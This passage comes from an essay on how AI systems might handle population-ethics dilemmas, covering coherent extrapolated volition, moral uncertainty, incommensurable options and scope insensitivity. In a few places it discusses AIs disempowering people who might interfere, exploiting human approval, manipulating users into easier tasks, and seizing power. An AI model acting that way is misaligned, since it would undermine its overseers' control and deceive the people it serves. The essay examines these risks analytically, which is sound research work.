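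To measure the practical effect, they ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. They assume 10 billion people now with welfare 1, a possible future population of 10^17 people with welfare 2, a background population with welfare 0, and a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. With no background population, averaging would have each present person give up about 2 units of welfare per unit of reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The figure rises to about 4,001 with a background population of 10^13 and to 19.99 million with one of 10^20. The matching critical-level view gives 20 million. At that rate, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth 2 percent of each present person's welfare.

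Tarsney and Thomas's 2020 preprint suggests that real backgrounds are that large. It estimates that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion were alive at a time and each lived ten years. The total is still about 2.3 × 10^13, over a thousand times the present human population, if the animals are weighted by lifespan and brain cells, treating them all as mice. A defender of averaging might say that a mouse should count for much less than a person, but the preprint adds that it is hard to give animals less weight on such grounds without also giving some humans less.

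The defender could instead count only the people and animals whose lives lie in the future that a choice might affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the whole world better. Counting this way can also bring two people who hold the same theory into conflict. Suppose Ann first chooses between creating someone at welfare 0 who will die before Ben decides and someone at −1 who will live afterwards. Ben then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one at 6.

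If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life as past and creates the one person at 6. From Ann's point of view, the average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben does better by adding three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. So Ann creates the miserable person, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

Even a theory that counts only the future would have to include a large background population, because most choices hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. The defender can more reasonably question how the background's average welfare affects the result. If small animals make up most of the background, the average is probably near zero and perhaps negative. If advanced alien civilisations do, it could be anything. Averaging may therefore behave like a critical-level view with an unknown critical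 level.

The results weaken one motive for adopting these theories, although Tarsney and Thomas don't treat them mainly as a reason to reject the theories. With a neutral background population, averaging implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a given number of excellent ones. With a happy background population, it can imply that adding people with good lives is worse than adding people in misery. Someone who chose averaging to avoid such verdicts avoids them only in worlds with no background population.

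### How much the future is worth

The same mathematics affects how a ceiling on value applies to humanity's future. *No easy eutopia* sets extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. The question is then what score to give a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, mostly without war, suffering or environmental damage.

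If value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, common-sense utopia scores almost nothing. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. A 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that choice appalling, and the essay presents this as a reason to consider bounded value. In one illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. A gamble between the best future and extinction is therefore better than the utopia if its chance of success is above 1 in 10,000 on the unbounded view, or above 80 percent on the bounded one.

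To produce the second result, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change its total value only slightly, and even a curve that levels off is almost straight over a small enough range. A view that puts a ceiling on the difference humanity makes can violate stochastic dominance by rejecting an option that has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

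The view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. It could cap the total good and the total bad separately, then subtract the bad from the good. Suppose the ceiling for each is 1, common-sense utopia, confined to one star system, scores 0.5, and bad things follow the same curve. Suppose also that a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars uses one part in 10^22 of its resources for something bad. Its good things score almost 1, but one star system's worth of bad things subtracts 0.5, so the whole civilisation scores no more than common-sense utopia does.

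Another version of the view subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the result. Small flaws then do little harm, and according to the essay, this is the only version that is easy to satisfy. But on this version, a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out, has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great, which is hard to believe.

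A view that puts a ceiling on the value of good things without a matching floor for bad ones also risks favouring extinction over a future that would almost certainly be wonderful. In the essay's illustration, the worst feasible future scores −10,000, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

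## The view that the choice should be left to moral theory or to reflection

People who trust principles and people who trust case judgments disagree, and neither side has convinced the other. Some researchers would instead give an AI a procedure for choosing. For example, the AI might predict what people would conclude if they learned and thought much more, or weigh rival moral theories by how likely each is to be right.

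### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition. In a paper of that name, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B, and extrapolating his volition means working out what a changed version of Fred would want.

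The proposal has the AI model people as they would be after four changes. They know more, think faster, and are more like the people they wish they were. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI disregards his wish to kill Steve. Finally, people have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model how they would influence one another instead of imagining each of them alone.

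Yudkowsky expects some extrapolations to go badly. He uses "spread" for volitions that are hard to predict, "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and "muddle" for self-contradiction. For example, someone is muddled if they would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if they weren't offered one. Someone who thinks that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z is muddled about Huemer's three worlds.

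The AI then looks for agreement between people, considering how strong their preferences are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI also needs more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose our extrapolated selves, after changing almost beyond recognition, would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand now. Yudkowsky thinks that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

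If the idealized judgments still conflict, the AI should act only where they agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, gives the example of people who all want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement even about survival, its designers should suspect their method of extrapolation. Where reflection could lead to several conclusions, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep acceptable options open and not decide for itself, according to a remark quoted on a forum page also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A young AI that finds humanity's volition too chaotic to extrapolate should ask a programmer or shut down safely.

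Arbital also considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, find out which they enjoy most, or explain that these preferences are circular and ask what they want done about it. The first and third methods also work for Huemer's worlds, but the second doesn't, because the dispute there is about how to compare great enjoyment for a few people with slight enjoyment for many.

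The proposal's main attraction is that people who disagree about the answer may still accept the procedure. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would agree to program the other's figure or a compromise figure into an AI, but they could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion and someone who rejects it could make a similar agreement, at least until they learned the result. Arbital does not recommend the procedure for anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too hard to get right.

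### Doing philosophy as humans do

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith considers AIs with more limited tasks. He works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers test accounts of "knowledge" or "right action" on strange examples, aiming for reflective equilibrium. AI systems face a similar problem in situations unlike their training.

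There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Carlsmith asks, for example, whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Different value systems give different answers, and so may different ways of refining the same value system. People may still care about one way of extending a concept because it is theirs, even if they can't describe it. Teaching an AI ethics might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

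Carlsmith separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligent AI would probably have the ability. But it might, for instance, correctly predict that people would still refuse to add up hangnail pains after long reflection, and the AI might then add them up anyway. Carlsmith therefore expects disposition to be the harder problem.

Asking people is not always a solution. Suppose an AI is trying to determine whether some way of persuading a person counts as manipulation. It may be able to predict that the person will say yes if asked one way and no if asked another, so choosing how to ask risks manipulating the answer.

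Carlsmith suggests training the disposition by collecting good examples of people extending a principle to a real case they have to decide, and by letting AIs reflect in contained settings to see what they conclude. But ethics has no experiments to check the results against. Researchers can observe a consensus among people, but it may be wrong.

### Assembling values from partial preferences

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast (2019), Stuart Armstrong discussed his research agenda, which aims to combine one person's preferences into a utility function that gives every outcome a number. He starts with partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. An AI would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation might create preferences the person didn't have. It would then extend each preference to other situations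 and add them all up, weighted by strength.

People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous or less biased. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The result need only be adequate, since he doesn't think people have one true utility function.

*Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, which develops part of the method, points out that partial preferences can form circles. Someone might think that Australia's coastal cities get nicer as you go clockwise, which cannot be true all the way round. The method then has to override at least one of these preferences. In an invented example, a person compares Huemer's worlds and rates the strength of each judgment. A simple way to combine the judgments is to use least squares to give the worlds scores whose gaps match those strengths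 as closely as possible.

| Judgment | Strength | Gap in scores | Strength after a meta-preference | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Z is better than A+ | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| A is better than Z | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At first, A ranks above Z. But suppose the person also wants to be guided by general principles, and this meta-preference reduces the strength of the last judgment from 4 to 1. Z then ranks above A. Both sets of scores are consistent, and each overrides something the person thinks.

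Armstrong later studied how to extend concepts, the subject of a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP. One example was what should happen to an AI's concept of mass when it learns about special relativity. The episode also covered whether there is only one right way to extend a concept, a question Carlsmith leaves open about ethics.

Charlie Steiner shares much of Armstrong's view in his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. For example, trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought taught them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that people have no unique set of true values, so we can't define this kind of failure in an AI as a difference between its measure and those values. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain,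 we could describe what they want in several ways, and Steiner thinks an AI should learn which kind of description people would like it to use.

These descriptions agree in ordinary life but differ in strange situations. Steiner thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in those situations, so an AI should avoid taking the world there. He doesn't think a wonderful world is hidden among them. A reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AIs to invent new technologies.

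### Looking to evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, instead proposes a scientific definition of human values as the preferences that people evolved to have, including those that help them live together in societies. It criticises coherent extrapolated volition as too vague, since nobody knows whether the process would settle on one result. Under the essay's definition, AIs could study human values as biologists study other evolved traits, and might also discover where people's judgments are likely to fail.

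Huemer treats an intuition's evolutionary origin as a reason to distrust it, but the essay treats that origin as a reason to include the intuition in the target. The two approaches need not conflict, because the essay tells an AI what humans value without making any claim about what is right.

The essay acknowledges that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes. They clearly count against killing everyone, but give little guidance on questions far from the environment in which humans evolved, probably including questions about vast populations. If Huemer is right that our ancestors never evolved a view on adding up the value of lives, studying evolved intuitions cannot reveal one. One commenter also noted that evolved values conflict with one another and include loyalty to one's own tribe, while concern for all humanity developed late.

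Some evolved values, such as a taste for sugar that leads to diabetes, also no longer suit people's surroundings. For important cases with no easy fix, the essay proposes something like Yudkowsky's procedure. The AIs would discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

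A different procedure from moral theory is to treat theories as uncertain hypotheses. To explain the version defended by the philosopher William MacAskill, the Prindle Institute (2022) uses Peter Singer's claim that giving nothing to the distant poor is as bad as letting a child drown. Someone who doubts Singer should perhaps still give something, because giving costs them only a little money if he is wrong, while refusing is terrible if he is right.

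The calculation works like expected value, with a person's credence in each theory in place of the probability of each outcome. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a theory on which option X is better than Y by 1 unit, and 1 percent credence in another on which Y is better by a million. The first theory adds 0.99 to the case for X and the second adds 10,000 to the case for Y. Y would still have the higher expected value at any credence in the second theory above about one in a million.

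This brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. However little credence someone gives a theory, it can determine the sum if it assigns large enough stakes, just as Bostrom's mugger could always promise more happy days. The person could ignore theories below some level of credence or cap the stakes, but these remedies resemble ignoring small probabilities and capping value, and have similar drawbacks.

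The calculation also needs a common unit. In Huemer's example, averaging puts A ahead of Z by 97, while the total view puts Z ahead by 200 million. If those numbers are on the same scale, someone 99 percent sure of averaging must choose Z. But neither theory implies that one point of average welfare matters as much as one point of total welfare. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, raises a similar problem about whether utilitarians think letting five people die is as bad as Kantians think killing one is. Harman concludes that the puzzle is mistaken because people should not choose by weighing their moral uncertainty in this way. On that view no common unit is needed, but a developer still has no way to choose between theories.

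Setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare by hand doesn't work for long. Eckersley notes that a rate that seems sensible for today's population could let total welfare far outweigh the average if technology allowed a much larger population. Suppose we divide total welfare by 8 billion and add the average. Eight billion people at level 10 then score 10 + 10 = 20, while eight trillion people at level 0.1 score 100 + 0.1 = 100.1, so the larger population ranks far higher.

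Another method rescales each theory so that its verdicts vary by the same amount across the options. With only two options, this makes the stakes equal, and the 99 percent theory wins. The method prevents a theory from winning merely by using large numbers, but it ignores any real difference between the stakes under each theory. The post *Arguments for moral indefinability* argues that such techniques are so abstract that they carry almost no moral force.

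### A parliament of theories

Bostrom proposed replacing the sum with negotiation. In his imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A theory with 1 percent credence gets one delegate in a hundred, however high its stakes. That delegate can still win on the issue they care about most by giving up influence on other issues. Arbital suggests that the same could apply to people, so that a minority who care strongly about animals could protect them if most people have only a weak preference for harming them.

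The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the delegates cannot agree. In Bostrom's original version, according to Arbital, a randomly chosen delegate would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards people who genuinely want to harm others. Suppose 99 percent of members would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of a random dictator to an ordinary member is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining.

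Eckersley argues that a parliament does not escape the impossibility theorems either. Its delegates still need to decide how much influence on one issue to give up for influence on another. Majority voting can also produce a circle, as in the survey of three policies where each lost to another by two to one. If the parliament produces a complete ranking of populations, the theorems apply to that ranking as they do to any other.

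### Objectives that stay uncertain

People have not agreed which of the theorems' conditions to give up, so Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one choice into an AI that makes important decisions. He thinks such a system should have an uncertain objective, and he describes two kinds.

The first kind leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that breaking a circle requires leaving at least two pairs unranked. If a system ranks A+ above A and Z above A+, transitivity already ranks Z above A, so that pair cannot be left unranked. In Broome's theory, the level at which an extra life adds value is vague, which seems to Eckersley to leave enough pairs unranked. If the vague range runs from 0 to 10, for example, A cannot be ranked against either A+ or Z, although Z is still better than A+.

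A system with unranked options still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equal, or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley considers none of these ideal, but thinks some will work in some settings.

The second kind gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that one outcome is better than another. In a circle of n judgments, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The judgments' probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgment has a probability of 1/n or more of being false. For Huemer's three worlds, a system must give at least one judgment a third or more.

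This limit becomes very weak for long chains. The devil's bargain has 50,000 swaps plus the judgment that the first ticket is better than the last, so the limit is 1 in 50,001. A system could be 99.998 percent sure that each swap was an improvement, and just as sure that the first ticket was better than the last. If it took whichever option was more likely to be better at each step, it would accept every swap and end up with the last ticket, despite being almost certain that the first was better. Comparing all the tickets at once would not help if the system gave equal probability to each ranking that violates just one judgment, because each of the 50,001 tickets would then have the same chance of being the best. One of Eckersley's rules would have the system ask for supervision unless one option was sufficiently more likely than the others to be best. This rule would stop the system only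 if it were applied to the whole series together.

Eckersley also suggests that uncertainty would make powerful AIs safer. He conjectures, without proof, that an AI certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of goals.

### The order of the arguments

Reflection may lead people to different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first. Someone who considers benign addition and then the step to equality may feel committed to Z by the time they picture it, while someone who pictures Z first may be so repelled that they reject benign addition. Both could end with consistent views. Ten arguments can come in about 3.6 million orders, and the advice to think longer doesn't specify which order to use.

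In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the extrapolation counts only arguments that people themselves would define as valid, not things that merely change their minds, such as a spiral pattern that hacked their brains. This rules out some manipulation, but the arguments about Z may all be valid and their order could still affect the conclusion. A better reply is that an AI could simulate people hearing the arguments in many orders and act only on conclusions that most orders lead to. Only experiments can show how much order affects real people. If it affects their views on Z, the AI would have to leave that question open.

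### People who reflect their way apart

Even if each person's reflection had one endpoint, different people might reach different ones. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values would end up in the same place. The forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that agreement gets harder the further the extrapolation goes, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes. One contributor would therefore combine people's present wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. The order might change the result, so it also has to be chosen.

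Carlsmith accepts that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and takes no strong stand on either. A commenter on his essay saw only two options and found neither acceptable. One was to impose a single philosophical tradition on everyone. The other was to have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions or some compromise between them.

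Yudkowsky replies that we should act on what people share and leave the rest open. This works well for preventing disasters, since people with very different ideals can all object to extinction, but less well for deciding how to use distant galaxies. On a view that puts a low ceiling on value, leaving the galaxies untouched forgoes almost no value, but on an unbounded view it could forgo nearly all of it. Waiting is a fair compromise only while people can still change their minds.

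### A rule for repairing the procedure

The procedures also need rules for resolving their own inconsistencies. Yudkowsky wants volitions extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated", but people's wishes about this can conflict too. Fred might want simple values and also want to keep every firm judgment he has. Armstrong notes that "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule favouring simple preferences would strengthen it. "I want complexity in my values" is just as simple, but strengthening it would weaken the rule. He avoids such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels, each applying only to those below, and by starting from a fixed method of combining them.

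Someone has to choose that method. Armstrong's version gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because the usual connections between concepts may not hold there. Choosing it already means taking a side in the dispute between Broome and Pummer over whether to trust judgments about enormous numbers.

Steiner accepts that the process is circular, but thinks people can reasonably want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without a deeper justification. Armstrong hopes that the details won't matter much, because almost any sensible way of combining people's preferences would include their strong wish not to be killed. That is a good reply when the aim is to avoid outcomes that nearly everyone hates, but it doesn't help with the choice between A and Z, where changing the strength of a single judgment reversed the result.

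## The view that no single answer exists and AI should not depend on one

Supporters of the first three views all look for a way to settle whether A is better than Z. A fourth view is that a person's values may not settle the question, however long that person reflects. Its supporters want AI systems that don't need the answer because they follow instructions, keep to familiar kinds of case, or ask people what to do. Someone who believes there is an answer could still prefer such a system, since the system wouldn't have to find the answer.

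### How far apart people's values may be

Yudkowsky argues that human value is "fragile", so a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. As in Alexander's argument, two ways of scoring outcomes can agree in ordinary cases but diverge at the extremes, where a powerful optimiser would search. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better than a random one on the right measure.

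Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as AI. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one in which people replay a single perfect experience forever and one in which they live inside machines that simulate a good life. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of such futures, given their values. If they kept those values after reflection, the argument implies that giving them control would be about as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as giving it to an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Even people with very similar outlooks can diverge. Classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, would at the limit favour a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would favour an empty one.

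Reflection might lead people who disagree to converge, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) also rejects the assumption that people who reason well will converge. Its quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. The paper rejects the assumption even for factual questions, which the fourth view doesn't need to do.

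Carlsmith does not conclude that people should trust only themselves. The same argument would tell them not to trust their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love can change someone's values slightly. He thinks many people would use such power far better than a paperclip maximiser would. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that he has not seen a rigorous version of the fragility argument. His case shows that nobody has established convergence, which is weaker than showing that people's values diverge.

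Another of Carlsmith's essays, *On the limits of idealized values*, raises doubts about whether even a single person has one answer. It examines the view that what you should value is whatever an idealised version of you would value. There are many ways to idealise a person, and their present values may not determine which one counts. Carlsmith doubts that the view can provide an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out.

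### Options that cannot be ranked

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) explains that a comparison would have no answer if neither option were better and the two were not equally good, and calls such options incommensurable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. The options were not equally good either, because a slightly greater contribution to the war would not have made fighting the better choice, as it would have if they had been equal.

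Wang borrows a model from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury. Each juror weighs the same considerations in a different but permissible way, and one option is better than another only if all the jurors agree that it is. Suppose a person could reasonably think a minute of torture is a million times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain, or a billion times as bad. A jury with one juror holding each view would compare two years of torture with various numbers of one-minute hangnail pains as follows.

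| Number of hangnail pains | Worse at a million to one | Worse at a billion to one | Jury's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | Torture | Torture | Torture is worse |
| 9 trillion | Hangnails | Torture | No ranking |
| 10 trillion | Hangnails | Torture | No ranking |
| 10 quadrillion | Hangnails | Hangnails | Hangnails are worse |

This ranking leaves some pairs unranked but has no cycles. Nine trillion hangnail pains are less bad than 10 trillion, but the jury ranks neither number against the torture. They can't both be exactly as bad as the torture, because if 10 trillion were, 9 trillion would be less bad. If a third juror shared Pummer's judgment that no number of hangnails is worse than the torture, the jury would also leave 10 quadrillion and every larger number unranked against it.

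Gaps seem to leave a person open to exploitation. Someone facing 9 trillion hangnail pains might accept a swap to the torture, since neither is worse, and then swap the torture for 10 trillion hangnail pains. They would end up with a trillion more pains than they started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* answers with an argument from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can avoid the loss if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would refuse the second swap because it gave up 9 trillion pains in the first. The agent has to remember its past choices, and two agents with the same values and options may act differently because of their histories.

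A minority of philosophers think that every such comparison has an answer and people don't know it. Wang disagrees but gives no argument. If the minority is right, an exact number of hangnail pains equals the torture. An AI that could not discover that number would face much the same practical problem as if the number did not exist, though it would have a reason to keep looking.

### What a record of choices leaves out

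Suppose a traveller chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. Wang notes that the traveller may prefer Lisbon, may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. A traveller who was indifferent, or who knew too little about either city, could have made the same choice. A model trained on such choices cannot distinguish these cases, even by its uncertainty, because a 50–50 prediction could reflect indifference, ignorance or incomparability.

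Developers often add to the problem by making raters choose even when the options are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment methods "flawed from the start" for this reason, and notes that such choices can make a fully rational person seem less than rational.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes between conflict and indifference as reasons someone might not be able to choose. A person feels torn between strong commitments when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers, but doesn't care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Forcing them to answer hides this difference. In simulations, a system needed considerably fewer questions to learn people's preferences when they could report indecision,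 even if their reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably say whether two options are incommensurable, equal or merely unclear. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but they would not represent the public. Flanigan and Si's result suggests that even a crude answer like "I can't decide" is worth collecting, though their respondents were simulated.

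They also show that asking about cases separately can make a person look inconsistent. Someone may want a self-driving car's rule to avoid harming any one group disproportionately. Whom the car should spare in one crash then depends on whom it spares in others, so the person's answers about separate crashes may seem to conflict even if their view of the whole rule is consistent. This explanation does not work for Huemer's three worlds, because each option there is already a whole world.

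### Concepts that only have to be good enough

Some early writing on AI alignment implied that an AI's concepts had to survive any amount of optimisation. Yudkowsky argued that people could not even build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and they did not. Having the AI ask people about each object would raise the same problem about what counts as asking. Carlsmith replies that a concept only needs to withstand the optimisation an AI actually applies to it. An AI that rules out dishonest actions puts much less strain on its concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

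Carlsmith illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. A model can recognise a cat in an unusual photograph even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. To produce the most catlike image possible, it would need a much more accurate concept, because the search would exploit any flaw. Carlsmith hopes that following instructions safely is more like recognising cats, since the AI has to notice and reject actions that break its instructions or seize power. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in almost every situation. Similarly, two AIs that would disagree about A and Z could both manage a hospital's appointments well.

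Carlsmith also suggests that borderline cases often matter less. For example, there may be no answer to whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, and the features that make it a borderline case of life may also make it less valuable to someone who values life. This reasoning does not carry over to vast populations, because Z is unusual for its size, and on the total view that size makes it valuable.

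Even an AI that follows instructions can still need precise concepts. People will want AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith accepts that an AI told to do this without lying may look for something just short of a lie, so its concept of lying would need to be more precise.

### Norms for a role

An AI that doesn't maximise anyone's values still needs a standard to meet. *Beyond Preferences* proposes that each AI should meet the norms appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help decide those norms. Developers already do part of this, since they usually ask raters to judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, not what would be best overall. These ratings can guide the chatbot's answers even though they don't show how the raters would rank whole worlds.

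A general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good human assistant, who does not assume that a person's preferences in one setting carry over to another. A good assistant also recognises that some choices are hard. For example, someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers security but no political freedom. The assistant should help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It could treat a question about A and Z the same way, by explaining what each answer would commit the person to.

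*Beyond Preferences* adds that gaps in an AI's preferences could make it safer. An assistant that adds up its success across all its tasks has a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. The paper suggests an assistant that compares outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks, so that it has no preference between different sequences. It acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

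Wang objects that the norms of a role can conflict just as values do. In the United States, sending donated livers farther gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys add medical risk. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and identified those that could not be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. The simulation was useful without ranking every policy, but it still left policymakers to choose among those it identified.

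People cannot always make the choice themselves. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang thinks it is fine to choose at random between Lisbon and Barcelona, but that doing so often seems wrong in a case like that of Sartre's student.

### Decisions that cannot be left open

The main objection to the fourth view is that some questions are too important to leave unanswered. Carlsmith's examples are early decisions about settling space and about global governance after advanced AI arrives. People may not understand these decisions well enough to guide an AI, and a wrong answer could become permanent.

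Suppose an AI is helping to draft rules for settling other planets. One rule would lead to a few very happy settlements, and another to enormous ones whose inhabitants have lives barely worth living. If the AI declines to compare these outcomes, one of them may still come about. People may adopt whichever rule is already in the draft, or the fastest-growing settlements may come to outnumber the rest.

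Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, doubts that an AI could instead get reliable answers by asking people. People formed their moral judgment in ordinary life, so someone asked about trillions of lives is like a model given inputs unlike its training data. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai adds that human evaluations "do not seem safe when subjected to superhuman optimization power". An AI searching for proposals that people will approve could find ones that exploit errors in people's judgment. Dai also worries that AIs may overtake people in most areas while remaining poor at philosophy, and that it might then be too late to pause.

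Dai's objection resembles Broome's doubts about intuition. If an AI asks people to choose between A and Z, it gets the same kind of judgments that conflicted in the first place.

Carlsmith responds that people can postpone the hardest questions if they handle the next few steps well. Developers should first build AIs that don't seize power and that can help with work such as safety research, which does not require them to reason exactly as people do. Those AIs could then help people approach the harder questions, perhaps by building AIs whose reasoning is more human or by emulating human brains on computers. Carlsmith admits that some questions cannot wait. AIs that can give this help could also manipulate the people they work with, so developers need to deal with manipulation early. Comparisons between vast populations can probably wait longer, unless early decisions about space settle them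 by default.

Dividing power may also make the answer less urgent. Carlsmith points out that people have never shared one set of values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from imposing theirs on the rest. If no person or AI controls the future, nobody's view of Z has to be exactly right. But he does not think dividing power is enough, because a world shared by many AIs that cared nothing for people could still be terrible for people.

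Deciding slowly keeps options open, but it is not neutral between the theories, because it favours A for as long as the delay lasts. A world like A can usually grow into a world like Z later, but a world of 100 million people cannot quickly shrink to one million without a catastrophe. On the total view, each generation spent at A instead of Z loses 200 million units of welfare.

That loss may still be worth accepting. If the decision governs a thousand generations, waiting one generation loses about a thousandth of what is at stake, and even a supporter of the total view might give that up for a better chance of deciding well. But this works only if everyone waits, because a group that began settling early could make the decision for everyone else.

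## Whether insensitivity to numbers is a mistake or a preference

Supporters of the fourth view want AI systems to ask people about hard choices, which helps only if people's answers depend on the facts that matter. Several well-known surveys suggest that people value a harm or benefit almost the same however many people or animals it affects, which researchers call scope insensitivity.

If scope insensitivity is a mistake, it supports Broome's distrust of intuitions about large numbers, and an AI that learns from people should correct for it. If people do care less about each additional bird or life, the insensitivity is part of their values, and an AI that corrected for it would override those values.

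### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 a US appeals court ruled that polluters must pay for the loss people feel when a spill harms nature they never visit, provided someone can measure that loss reliably. Economists measure it with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells. Exxon, whose tanker had spilled oil off Alaska that year, funded several tests of the method.

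The best-known test is a survey about birds, which Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) cite in *Contingent valuation* as evidence against that method. They recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. Each shopper read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds were dying each year in open ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this. The researchers then asked for the most the shopper's household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. After they removed unusable answers and outliers, the average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups.

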